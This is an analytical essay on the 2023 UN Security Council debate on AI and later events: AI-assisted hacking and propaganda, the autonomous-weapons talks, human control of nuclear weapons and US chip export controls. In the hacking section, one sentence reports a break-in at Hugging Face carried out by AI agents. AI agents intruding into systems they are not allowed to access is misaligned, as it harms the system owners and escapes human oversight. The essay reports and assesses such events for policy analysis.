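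Evidence for his warning began to emerge in 2025. That August, Anthropic described criminals who had used Claude for extortion and to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. According to The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025), the cases also included the targeting of critical infrastructure, and those involved included North Korean operatives and a group linked to China.

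In November the company reported an espionage campaign, also linked to China, in which Claude did much of the hacking. According to Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, the attackers targeted government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them. The September 2026 report added a suspected Russian campaign against Ukraine, which Vicens and Baptista (2026) also described as espionage in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*.

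Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and found that 67.3%, or about 560, had used AI to build attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure covers only banned accounts, so it does not measure what proportion of the world's cyberattacks involve AI.

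The International AI Safety Report, an expert review supported by more than 30 countries, found in 2026 that criminals were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools to people who lacked the skill to build their own, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. This supports Guterres's remark that the technical and financial barriers were low even for criminals and terrorists.

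Less evidence supports his claim about the UN. Press accounts of these cases name governments, companies and banks as targets, not peacekeepers or aid workers. There is more support for the French representative's point that AI systems could themselves be vulnerable to attack. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of sorts, although the intruders were AI agents and not criminals.

### Disinformation in Africa, Ukraine and Moldova

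Cleverly was certain that AI was already changing disinformation, but most of the other speakers' examples concerned older problems. Guterres said generative AI "could be a defining moment" for disinformation and hate speech, then cited social media as proof of what can go wrong. The survey of peacekeepers in the British concept note also covered false information in general.

France's Nicolas de Rivière came closest to a specific accusation. He said generative AI could worsen information warfare by mass-producing cheap content tailored to each recipient, and pointed to the disinformation campaigns in the Central African Republic and Mali and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine. He named Russia only in connection with Ukraine, but Russian mercenaries were working in both African countries, and France had withdrawn its last troops from both in 2022.

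The campaigns in Africa existed, but de Rivière did not say that anyone had used AI in them. France was not neutral either. In December 2020 Facebook removed rival networks of fake accounts aimed at people in the two countries, and linked some of them to Russia and one to people associated with the French military. A better example would have been the fake video of President Zelensky that hackers put on a Ukrainian news site in March 2022, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The deepfake was crude and fooled few people, but it was the kind of wartime use of AI that worried the Council.

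Albania's Ferit Hoxha said some countries, which he did not name, were continually misusing digital technologies to interfere in other countries' democratic processes, spread hatred and incite violence. He said AI "will provide infinite possibilities" to the same people. He was right to describe the interference as current and AI's role in it as mostly still to come, though "infinite" was perhaps an exaggeration.

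The prediction has partly come true. Russian state media used Claude to write propaganda disguised as independent reporting, including invented claims about an election in Moldova, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The case involves both the cheap content and the election meddling that de Rivière and Hoxha respectively described. It shows that the propagandists found AI useful, but not that Moldovans believed them. Propaganda was also plentiful before AI made it cheaper.

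Deepfakes have also become more common, though the harm has been less political than the speakers expected. AAP's summary of the Safety Report mentions fraud, scams and non-consensual sexual images. In the debate, Mozambique was the only member to bring up scams, and nobody mentioned sexual images.

Hoxha and the United Arab Emirates' minister, Omran Sharaf, chaired an Arria-formula meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation on 19 December 2023. Their concept note, published by Security Council Report, said the meeting would build on the July briefing. Few later events have a documented link to that briefing. The note still used a problem of social media to illustrate its warning about AI, stating as fact that hate speech was on the rise but saying only that AI "has the potential to" make conflicts worse.

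### Russia's counter-accusation

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy spoke last. According to the UN Security Council's record, he said that the main threat came from "unscrupulous champions of AI" in the Western democracies, not from AI itself. He said that American intelligence services interfered in the big technology companies, manipulated content-moderation algorithms and tracked users, and that algorithms were learning to publish fakes and block "truths that hurt". He also called Meta an extremist company and said it had allowed posts calling for the killing of Russians.

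The accusation against Meta has some basis. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the company temporarily let some users call for violence against the invaders. It then said that the exception applied only in Ukraine and did not cover violence against Russians in general. Polyanskiy left out the invasion and these limits, and he blamed AI for a decision made by Meta's managers.

His claim about government pressure also had some basis. Two weeks before the meeting, an American judge had barred many federal officials from urging social media companies to take down lawful posts. An appeals court soon suspended the order, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 2024 without deciding whether the pressure had been illegal. But complaining to Facebook about a post is very different from rewriting its algorithms, and Polyanskiy offered no evidence that spies had done that.

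His complaint was more relevant to the AI of 2023 than France's African examples were. Social media companies were using machine learning to rank and remove posts, so a government that could influence those systems would have real power over what people read. He weakened this reasonable concern by applying it only to the West, when Russia itself had blocked Facebook in March 2022.

### Terrorism

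Guterres warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction "on an unimaginable scale". China's Zhang Jun said that misuse by terrorists or extremists "will pose a significant threat to international peace and security". Neither speaker named a specific group, method or date.

Japan's minister said his government had held an event at the UN in June on terrorists' misuse of AI, together with the UN's counter-terrorism office and its crime research institute. He did not tell the Council what the participants had found. Gabon's representative said terrorist and criminal groups could take advantage of AI. She also described networks of hackers who had stepped up their attacks and data thefts in recent years, but did not say that they were terrorists or that they had used AI.

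Ghana's representative gave the most careful warning. He worried about the misuse of drones in Africa, "where terrorist groups may be experimenting with such technologies". (The record has "unarmed aerial vehicles", presumably a slip for "unmanned".) Drones don't need AI, since a person can fly one by remote control, but the representative at least named a technology and a place that someone could monitor.

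A case resembling what he warned of emerged three years later, though not in Africa. Anthropic found people trying to use Claude to write software for conventional weapons, including missiles, armed drones and bombs. Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The New York Times concluded from the context that the Yemeni case involved the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran that the United States lists as a terrorist group. The Houthis also govern much of northern Yemen and fight with ballistic missiles, so they are closer to an army than to a small terrorist cell. The newspaper also reported that American security officials are increasingly worried about terrorist networks' use of AI.

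### How the warnings have held up

The warnings about hacking and propaganda have come true. Criminals and people linked to governments now use AI for both, and the evidence includes specific operations against known types of victims. This evidence emerged well after July 2023, so it supports those who predicted such uses more than it supports Guterres, who said they were already happening.

No one has proven that AI has helped anyone make a biological or chemical weapon, that it has been behind attacks on UN missions, or that AI propaganda has changed the result of an election. The warning about biological weapons deserves the most attention because a single success could kill a great many people and the models are getting better at giving advice. Polyanskiy's claim about American spies inside the algorithms is also unproven, and he gave the Council no way to test it.

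Much of the rest was too vague to check. No event could disprove the claim that AI offers "infinite possibilities", and almost any attack would fit Zhang's "significant threat". Brazil's remark about chemicals was exaggerated, but it could be checked because it referred to a real experiment.

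## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Guterres also wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some lethal autonomous weapons systems, which are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wanted them to agree that human control over nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn".

Guterres had been calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018. Governments had discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. The deadline was new in July 2023. It came from the New Agenda for Peace, which Guterres published two days after the Council met. That October he repeated the deadline in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president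 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

### Two conditions joined by "and"

The treaty Guterres described would prohibit weapons that "function without human control or oversight". In the same sentence he added a second condition, "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", the body of law that protects civilians and others who are not fighting. If a weapon has to meet both conditions before the ban applies, the ban is narrow:

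| | Could be used lawfully | Could not be used lawfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Under human control or oversight** | Permitted | Outside the ban, but already illegal to use |
| **Without either** | Permitted | Prohibited |

On this reading, an army could keep a weapon that chose and killed its targets with nobody watching, provided there was some lawful way to use it, as there nearly always is. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank would be dangerous in a town, but a commander could lawfully use it against a column of tanks in an empty desert. The words "or oversight" narrow the ban further. Many warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. A sailor who can switch the gun off is overseeing it, even if he never approves a shot.

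The strict reading also has the odd result that the treaty would not prohibit any currently lawful use of a weapon, because it is already illegal to use one that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The treaty might still be worth having, because governments could use it to agree on which weapons cannot comply and to forbid anyone to develop or sell them.

Guterres may have meant a broader prohibition. The second condition could describe all weapons without human control, meaning that none of them can comply with the law. A few minutes earlier, he had said he agreed with the experts who recommended prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons "without human control", with no second condition. His policy brief also asked states to regulate all other autonomous weapons, a request he left out of his speech. That regulation would have covered the weapons in the "permitted" boxes.

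The effect of a ban on autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. One was that nobody could stop it once it had started, and another was that it could teach itself to do things its users did not expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban covering only weapons with all five characteristics would restrict China very little.

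### A truck in a valley

Malta's representative, Vanessa Frazier, told the Council that machines "cannot make human-like decisions" about three principles of humanitarian law. Ecuador's named the same three:

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
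- **Precaution:** they must do what they feasibly can to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone into a valley to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. Of the 1,000 trucks in the valley, 20 carry launchers. The drone's software recognises 95% of the launchers and mistakes 2% of the other trucks for launchers. It will pick out 19 launchers and about 20 ordinary trucks (2% of 980), so about half of its strikes will hit the wrong target. The principle of distinction between military and civilian targets is hard to satisfy when ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers, because even a low error rate then produces many victims.

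The drone might find a real launcher parked beside a house with a family inside. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, a commander might be able to attack it lawfully. If it has broken down and has no rockets left, destroying it would achieve almost nothing and the family's deaths would be excessive. The launcher may look the same from the air in both cases. Even for someone who knew all the facts, the law sets no ratio between lives and military advantage, so the programmers have no correct number to put into the software.

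Precaution also raises the question of whether to wait. The truck might drive away from the house in ten minutes, or the driver might get out with his hands up, and a person or a machine has to notice and call off the strike.

Malta's argument is weakest on distinction, because recognition software improves. If the rate of mistakes fell from 2% to 0.1%, the drone would mistake about one ordinary truck for a launcher, instead of 20. An enemy would also learn to disguise launchers, so results from a test range might not hold for long in a war. Better recognition helps much less with proportionality, which depends on how much the launcher matters that night. A commander could make part of that judgment in advance by letting the drone attack only on an empty stretch of road, for one hour. But this is a form of human control, so it supports Ecuador's demand that all weapons remain subject to human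 judgment.

### The argument that machines would make fewer mistakes

The United Arab Emirates' minister, Omran Sharaf, said that AI could help keep responses in conflicts proportionate and make governments less likely to blame an attack on the wrong party. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said that the military use of AI could "enhance international security". Both were hinting at a serious case for military AI, though neither argued for removing people from decisions to kill.

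Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some want revenge. A drone has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until the target is more certain, and software can estimate the area of a blast faster than a person. People with full control over a weapon also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's.

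This argument supports giving people better information more strongly than it supports taking them out of the decision. Suppose trained analysts check each of the 39 trucks the software picks out in the valley. If they reject nine in ten of the ordinary trucks and keep 95% of the launchers, the army will strike about 18 launchers and two ordinary trucks. That is far better than the drone's results alone, and the analysts check only 39 trucks instead of 1,000.

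The analysts' review is useful only if they have time to look. An analyst who has five seconds for each truck will probably approve whatever the software suggests, and the army can still report that a human made every decision. Zeng Yi raised this problem in his briefing. He wanted human control of all AI-enabled weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible", and gave cognitive overload as an example of what to avoid.

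Even if a machine one day made fewer mistakes than people assisted by machines, the question of who answers for the deaths would remain. Brazil's representative quoted one of the guiding principles from 2019, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander who launched the drone is accountable. That works if the commander could have foreseen what the drone would do, but otherwise a court would either punish him for something outside his control or punish nobody.

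### What the members wanted

None of the fifteen members mentioned the 2026 deadline. On the weapons themselves, they ranged from wanting a ban to barely mentioning the subject.

Ecuador's representative, Hernán Pérez Loose, made the broadest demands. He rejected the militarisation of AI altogether and said that states should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons where it was not possible to ensure sufficient human control "as well as" respect for the three principles. Guterres's similar wording, read strictly, would ban a weapon only if it failed both tests. Under Ecuador's version, a weapon would have to pass both to be allowed, so an unsupervised weapon would be banned even if someone could use it lawfully. Pérez Loose was speaking Spanish, so perhaps the translated "as well as" should not be given too much weight, although a treaty's scope would depend on such wording.

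Frazier said states should ban the lethal autonomous weapons then using AI, and regulate only weapons that fully respected humanitarian and human rights law. Switzerland's representative also wanted "prohibitions and restrictions". In the Geneva talks, many states already wanted to ban the worst systems and set limits on the rest.

Brazil's Sérgio França Danese asked for meaningful human control and for swift work on new norms, but did not demand a ban. He also wanted weapons with autonomous functions to be free of bias. A biased drone might, for example, mistake men of one ethnic group for fighters more often than other men.

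Ghana's Harold Agyeman called autonomous weapons a "foremost source of concern". He accepted that states might want them because they would lose fewer soldiers, but thought that rivals would build their own to cancel the advantage, as they had with nuclear weapons. He proposed a modest remedy in which states would voluntarily tell each other about their AI-enabled systems and policies, to avoid a war nobody intended. This was one of the few proposals that two hostile governments could have started on at once, though rivals may well keep their best systems secret.

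Japan, France and Russia all pointed to the Geneva talks, but they seem to have wanted different things from them. Japan promised to keep contributing to rule-making. France wanted a framework to ensure that future wars respected humanitarian law. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy cited the talks mainly as a reason for the Council to leave the subject alone, saying it would be "counterproductive" to duplicate the work. He was right that experts were already discussing it there. But the Geneva talks run by consensus, so Russia could block any result. It could also veto a Council resolution, so it lost nothing by preferring Geneva.

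As an alternative to a treaty, the United States offered the political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy that it had proposed in February 2023. Any state could endorse the declaration, which would not be legally binding. DeLaurentis said that a human chain of command had to answer for any military use of AI, and that governments should try to reduce accidents and unintended bias. Requiring a chain of command is looser than requiring control over each attack, because an officer can be accountable for a drone that he sent out and then lost contact with.

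China's Zhang Jun wanted the world to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". Taken literally, this goes further than Guterres did, but Zhang did not call for a treaty, and China's 2022 definition covered very few weapons. He also opposed using AI to seek military hegemony or to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial integrity. The objection to hegemony was presumably aimed at the United States. Both objections apply even to weapons under full human control.

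James Cleverly said only that AI raised moral questions about "accountability for lethal decisions on the battlefield". He did not name autonomous weapons, an omission that campaigners criticised. Albania mentioned them in a list of dangers. Gabon, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates did not discuss them.

### Geneva, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, four months after the Council met, the parties to the Convention renewed the mandate of their expert group on autonomous weapons, a decision quoted in the UN's *Final report* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty. The parties set a deadline of 2026, the year in which Guterres wanted the treaty finished.

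The experts were still arguing about human control at the start of that year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, described one delegation that wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any system that did not allow meaningful human control. Others complained that the draft had dropped earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. The delegation's proposal would have resolved the problem in Guterres's definition, because a lack of human control would have been enough by itself to prohibit a system.

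In March the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called progress urgent, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. The group was trying to agree on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later, and it did so on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though campaigners complained that leading countries were delaying.

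By then many governments were ready to go further. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In November the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher total, but it counted support for a binding agreement in principle, which a state can give without accepting a particular draft.

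The decision fell to the Convention's review conference, which met in Geneva for a week and ended on 21 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria and Chile had proposed such negotiations in 2018, though Brazil's ambassador did not ask the Council for a treaty in 2023. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The proposal failed because every party had to agree to it.

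Instead, the expert group received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide at the end whether to make it binding. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group can now write a complete text and not just its elements. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Fihn's description seems closer to the truth, because the governments put off the one decision that had divided them, and any of them can block it again in 2028.

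Guterres had asked the Council to conclude negotiations by 2026. ABC News reported the target as launching them by then, which is much easier. States did neither. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

In 2021 UN experts told the Security Council that forces in Libya might have used a drone that could attack without a link to its operator, though they did not establish that it had killed anyone. According to ABC News, activists now say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not yet in large numbers. If that is right, governments still have some time to ban these weapons, which will be harder once many armies depend on them.

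Supporters could also negotiate a treaty without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had failed to produce a ban. Such a treaty doesn't need the consent of the United States or Russia and can put some pressure on countries that stay outside. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and five European states near Russia decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban because they thought they might need mines. A ban on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if the main producers didn't join.

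In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, the ICRC argues for a different limit, a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. An army could not send an autonomous drone to hunt fighters, even if someone thought it could tell them from farmers. It could still send one to attack launchers, under whatever limits states agreed. The ban would avoid much of the argument about how much human control is enough, but a family beside a launcher would still depend on other rules for protection.

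### Votes in New York and the American declaration

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. The Assembly asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A second resolution a year later led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The United States changed sides that autumn and voted against a third resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

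Most of the governments in these large majorities were voting for more discussion, so the 98 that support a binding agreement are a better measure of demand for a treaty.

The Assembly also responded to Guterres's wider request for norms on military AI, adopting its first resolution on the subject in December 2024. Russia and North Korea voted against it. Three months earlier, world leaders had met at the Summit of the Future, which Guterres had recommended to the Council as an ideal opportunity for decisions. They promised to advance the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons "with urgency" but did not adopt his deadline.

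The American declaration progressed faster, as voluntary texts usually do. Washington published a revised version in November 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France and Japan but not China or Russia. Endorsing governments agree, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But nobody checks whether they do, and a state can endorse the declaration and still build autonomous weapons.

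Three days after the Geneva conference ended, the Security Council returned to the subject in an open debate on conflict and rapid technological change. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, said that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". Guterres had asked the Council for much the same thing in 2023.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Only two members addressed Guterres's nuclear principle or a similar one. Ecuador's representative shared his concern about a link between AI and nuclear weapons, and Brazil's said states should not allow even the possibility of such a link. Zeng said in his briefing that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He also described a boy who had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the Earth from an asteroid. Zeng doubted the science but preferred the boy's idea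 to using AI to help people attack one another.

All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and none of them mentioned AI in nuclear command. Cleverly came nearest when he said that AI challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence. The silence is odd because Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American declaration that DeLaurentis was promoting included a similar promise at the time, but the revised version of November 2023 left it out.

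The word "informing" matters because a launch is the last of several steps. Satellites and radars detect something, and officers judge whether it is an attack and warn the leader. The leader decides what to do, and crews carry out the order. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five, and reported a false alarm. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

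Petrov did not control any missiles. If software had done his job and passed the warning on as genuine, a human leader would still have made the final decision, but with bad information and only minutes to decide. A promise to keep a person at the last step is therefore much weaker than one that also covers the warning. But AI might help an officer like Petrov by spotting the pattern of a false alarm. Brazil's position, if it meant keeping AI out of the whole system, would rule out this help too. A sensible rule would probably allow AI to assist with warnings as long as people checked them against a separate source.

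On 16 November 2024, meeting in Peru, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together, and China had not joined the 2022 promise. The statement is close to what Guterres had asked for, but there is no sign that his speech led to it. American officials had been pressing China and Russia on the point for months, and diplomats had discussed AI's risks with China in Geneva that May.

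The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings that lead to it. It is not binding, and Russia was not a party to it. It would also be very hard to verify, since neither country will let the other inspect the software in its nuclear command. Both presidents gave up very little by agreeing to it, because neither wanted to hand his most important power to a machine. Its main value may be as a starting point for later talks.

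In late 2025, more than 110 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear weapons, voted against it. They were unwilling to let the Assembly set rules for how they command those weapons. The American vote does not prove that the United States has abandoned human control, since a government can oppose a resolution for many reasons.

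## The dispute over access to AI and its political use

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, and the American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke one after the other. Both said AI could speed up development and wanted governments to limit its dangers. Both also accused others of abusing technology, without naming them.

Zhang complained that "certain developed countries", almost certainly meaning the United States, were seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress. DeLaurentis said that no member state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He probably meant China above all, though his sentence also fits other governments, including Russia's.

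The English versions of Zhang's speech differ on how many countries he was accusing. The UN Security Council's record and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) refer to developed countries in the plural, but *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) has "a certain developed country". Chinese nouns rarely show number, so translators have to choose. Their choice affects whether the accusation points to the United States alone or could include its allies.

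### The chips and the clubs

The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips for training AI models. On 7 October 2022, nine months before the Council met, the United States restricted China's access to them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters would need a licence to send China the most powerful chips, or equipment for factories that could make advanced ones. Officials would normally refuse licences for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories. The rules also covered some chips made outside the United States and limited how Americans could help Chinese chipmakers.

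The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave mainly military reasons, but also said China used such chips to commit human rights abuses. One of its senior officials, Thea Rozman Kendler, said China was using its supercomputers to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens". DeLaurentis's accusation in the Council was therefore already part of the official case for the policy Zhang was attacking. Zhang was presumably responding to reasons like these when he said countries obstructed others "under different pretexts".

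He was right that the controls obstructed China, and American officials were fairly open about it. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. It is harder to say whether the obstruction was malicious. The same chip can train a model to read X-rays or to pick targets, and American officials can't easily check how it is used once it is in China, so the United States blocked both uses. That is a serious security argument, but the controls hurt Chinese hospitals and universities as well as the army.

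Zhang did not name the clubs either. He may have meant the Group of Seven or the Global Partnership on AI. Britain and Japan had both praised the Group of Seven's new Hiroshima process on AI earlier that morning. France had helped to launch the Global Partnership in 2020, but it was not very exclusive, since India and Brazil belonged to it. Cooperation between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands was a likelier source of real anger. Japanese and Dutch companies make machines essential to advanced chip factories, and both governments had agreed to restrict sales. Japan's restrictions took effect on 23 July, five days after the meeting.

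### Surveillance and censorship

DeLaurentis gave no example, but there were many. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police used in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app was part of a system that gathered data on residents and flagged some for investigation, including people who used a lot of electricity or avoided using their front doors.

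A more recent example of censorship came on 13 July 2023, five days before the Council met, when China published rules for generative AI. The rules required its output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbade content that incited people to overthrow the state. They made companies legally responsible for how their chatbots answered questions about Chinese politics.

Russia also fitted the description. On 4 July the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against it in the case of a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a protester. The police had used facial recognition to find him, and the court held that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The technology was also a problem outside authoritarian states. American police use it too, and in 2020 officers in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a false match. An important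 difference is that he was able to sue them.

Other speakers shared the worry. Guterres said the UN human rights chief was alarmed about "new levels of authoritarian surveillance". Japan's minister said AI should not be "a tool for rulers", and Ecuador's representative listed mass surveillance among its risks. Zhang did not respond to these concerns. He wanted each country to govern AI in its own way, which would let a government defend almost any use of it at home.

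### What poorer countries wanted

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, argued for access on the grounds that AI needs data, computing power, electricity, skills and infrastructure, which "are not evenly distributed across the globe". He thought AI could help poorer countries fight disease and predict disasters, but that it could also deepen inequality and so cause conflict.

His list shows how little the dispute over chips had to do with Mozambique. The United States did not stop Mozambicans from buying Nvidia's products, but they lacked the money for them, and fewer than half had electricity at home. Mozambique needed investment, which ending export controls would not have brought. China had the money, engineers and power stations but needed Washington's permission. Zhang nevertheless spoke of China and the developing countries as if they faced the same obstacle.

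Guterres had already set out a plan for the global digital pact that Gonçalves wanted. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), published two months earlier, he warned that many developing countries might end up supplying raw data and then paying for the services that companies built with it. Access was also unequal. According to the brief, two gigabytes of mobile data in 2022 cost 9.3% of average income in low-income countries and 0.4% in high-income ones.

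Gabon's representative said the benefits of technology used in peacekeeping would disappear when the foreign forces left unless local people learned to run it themselves.

### Russia's figures

Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy supplied most of the numbers on inequality. He told the Council that 89% of people in Europe had internet access, compared with only 25% in low-income countries. He said Guterres's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* covered the subject in detail, but that 2020 report gives different figures, putting internet use in 2019 at close to 87% in developed countries and 19% in the least developed.

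Most of what Polyanskiy said matches the opening pages of the 2023 brief instead, often phrase by phrase. The brief has the 89%, the smartphone that costs more than 40% of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and the $2.1 trillion that technology billionaires owned in 2022. Other claims changed on the way to the chamber:

| Subject | Polyanskiy, in the UN record | Guterres's brief |
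|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 25% of people have internet access | 21% of women use the internet |
| Trade | Almost two-thirds of global commerce and services takes place on digital platforms | Services that firms can deliver digitally make up almost two-thirds of trade in services |
| Skills | Under half of countries have government support for digital skills | Under half of countries track digital skills |

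Polyanskiy was speaking Russian, so the translator may have caused some of these differences. As worded, the claim about trade is badly wrong because it covers all the world's goods, but the 25% figure is about right. In November 2022 the UN's ITU estimated that 39% of young people in low-income countries were online, compared with 23% of other people there. If young people were a fifth of the population, the overall figure would be about 26%.

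After accusing Western governments and companies of manipulating information, Polyanskiy used the figures to argue that the profits of digital technology went to a few companies, states and rich people. He said people "carefully avoided" the subject of how unequally AI's benefits were shared, though Gonçalves and Zhang had both raised it that morning.

The gap between rich and poor countries that Polyanskiy described has not closed, and he did not offer to help close it. The ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports that 94% of people are online in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones. The share is 36% in Africa and between 88% and 93% in Europe, in the Americas and in the group of former Soviet states that includes Russia. Russia is therefore on the connected side of the gap, and the figures do not show that the West caused it.

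### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States and China each took their side of the dispute to the General Assembly the following year. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, its first on AI in general. The resolution asked governments not to use AI systems that were impossible to operate in line with human rights law, which was close to what DeLaurentis had told the Council. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China could cite against the chip controls.

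The United States and China each supported the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. This was a limited reconciliation, because neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. China did not have to change its censorship rules, nor did the United States have to sell any chips. Poorer countries gained a little more, because both texts committed governments in principle to narrowing the gap in access. There is no sign that the Council's meeting led to either resolution.

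### American chip controls, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, three months after Zhang's complaint, the United States tightened its controls through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia had been selling China slower chips designed to stay just inside the 2022 limits, and the new rules covered those too. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches abroad. The Bureau reminded them of this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

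By then President Trump had partly loosened the controls. Since 15 January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where previously they would normally have refused them. The H200 is a powerful chip, though not Nvidia's best. An American laboratory must test the chips first, and sales of any model to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

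The reasons had also changed since 2022. The Bureau justified the new policy as necessary to maintain American "technological superiority" and did not mention surveillance or human rights. The phrase recalls Zhang's "technological hegemony". The Americans would say that they want to stay ahead for their own security, not to dominate anyone, but a country subject to the controls may not see much difference.

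On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people interviewed for The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

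On 16 November the same department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had still been able to rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Chip sellers and data centres must now check who owns or controls their customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters also need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on.

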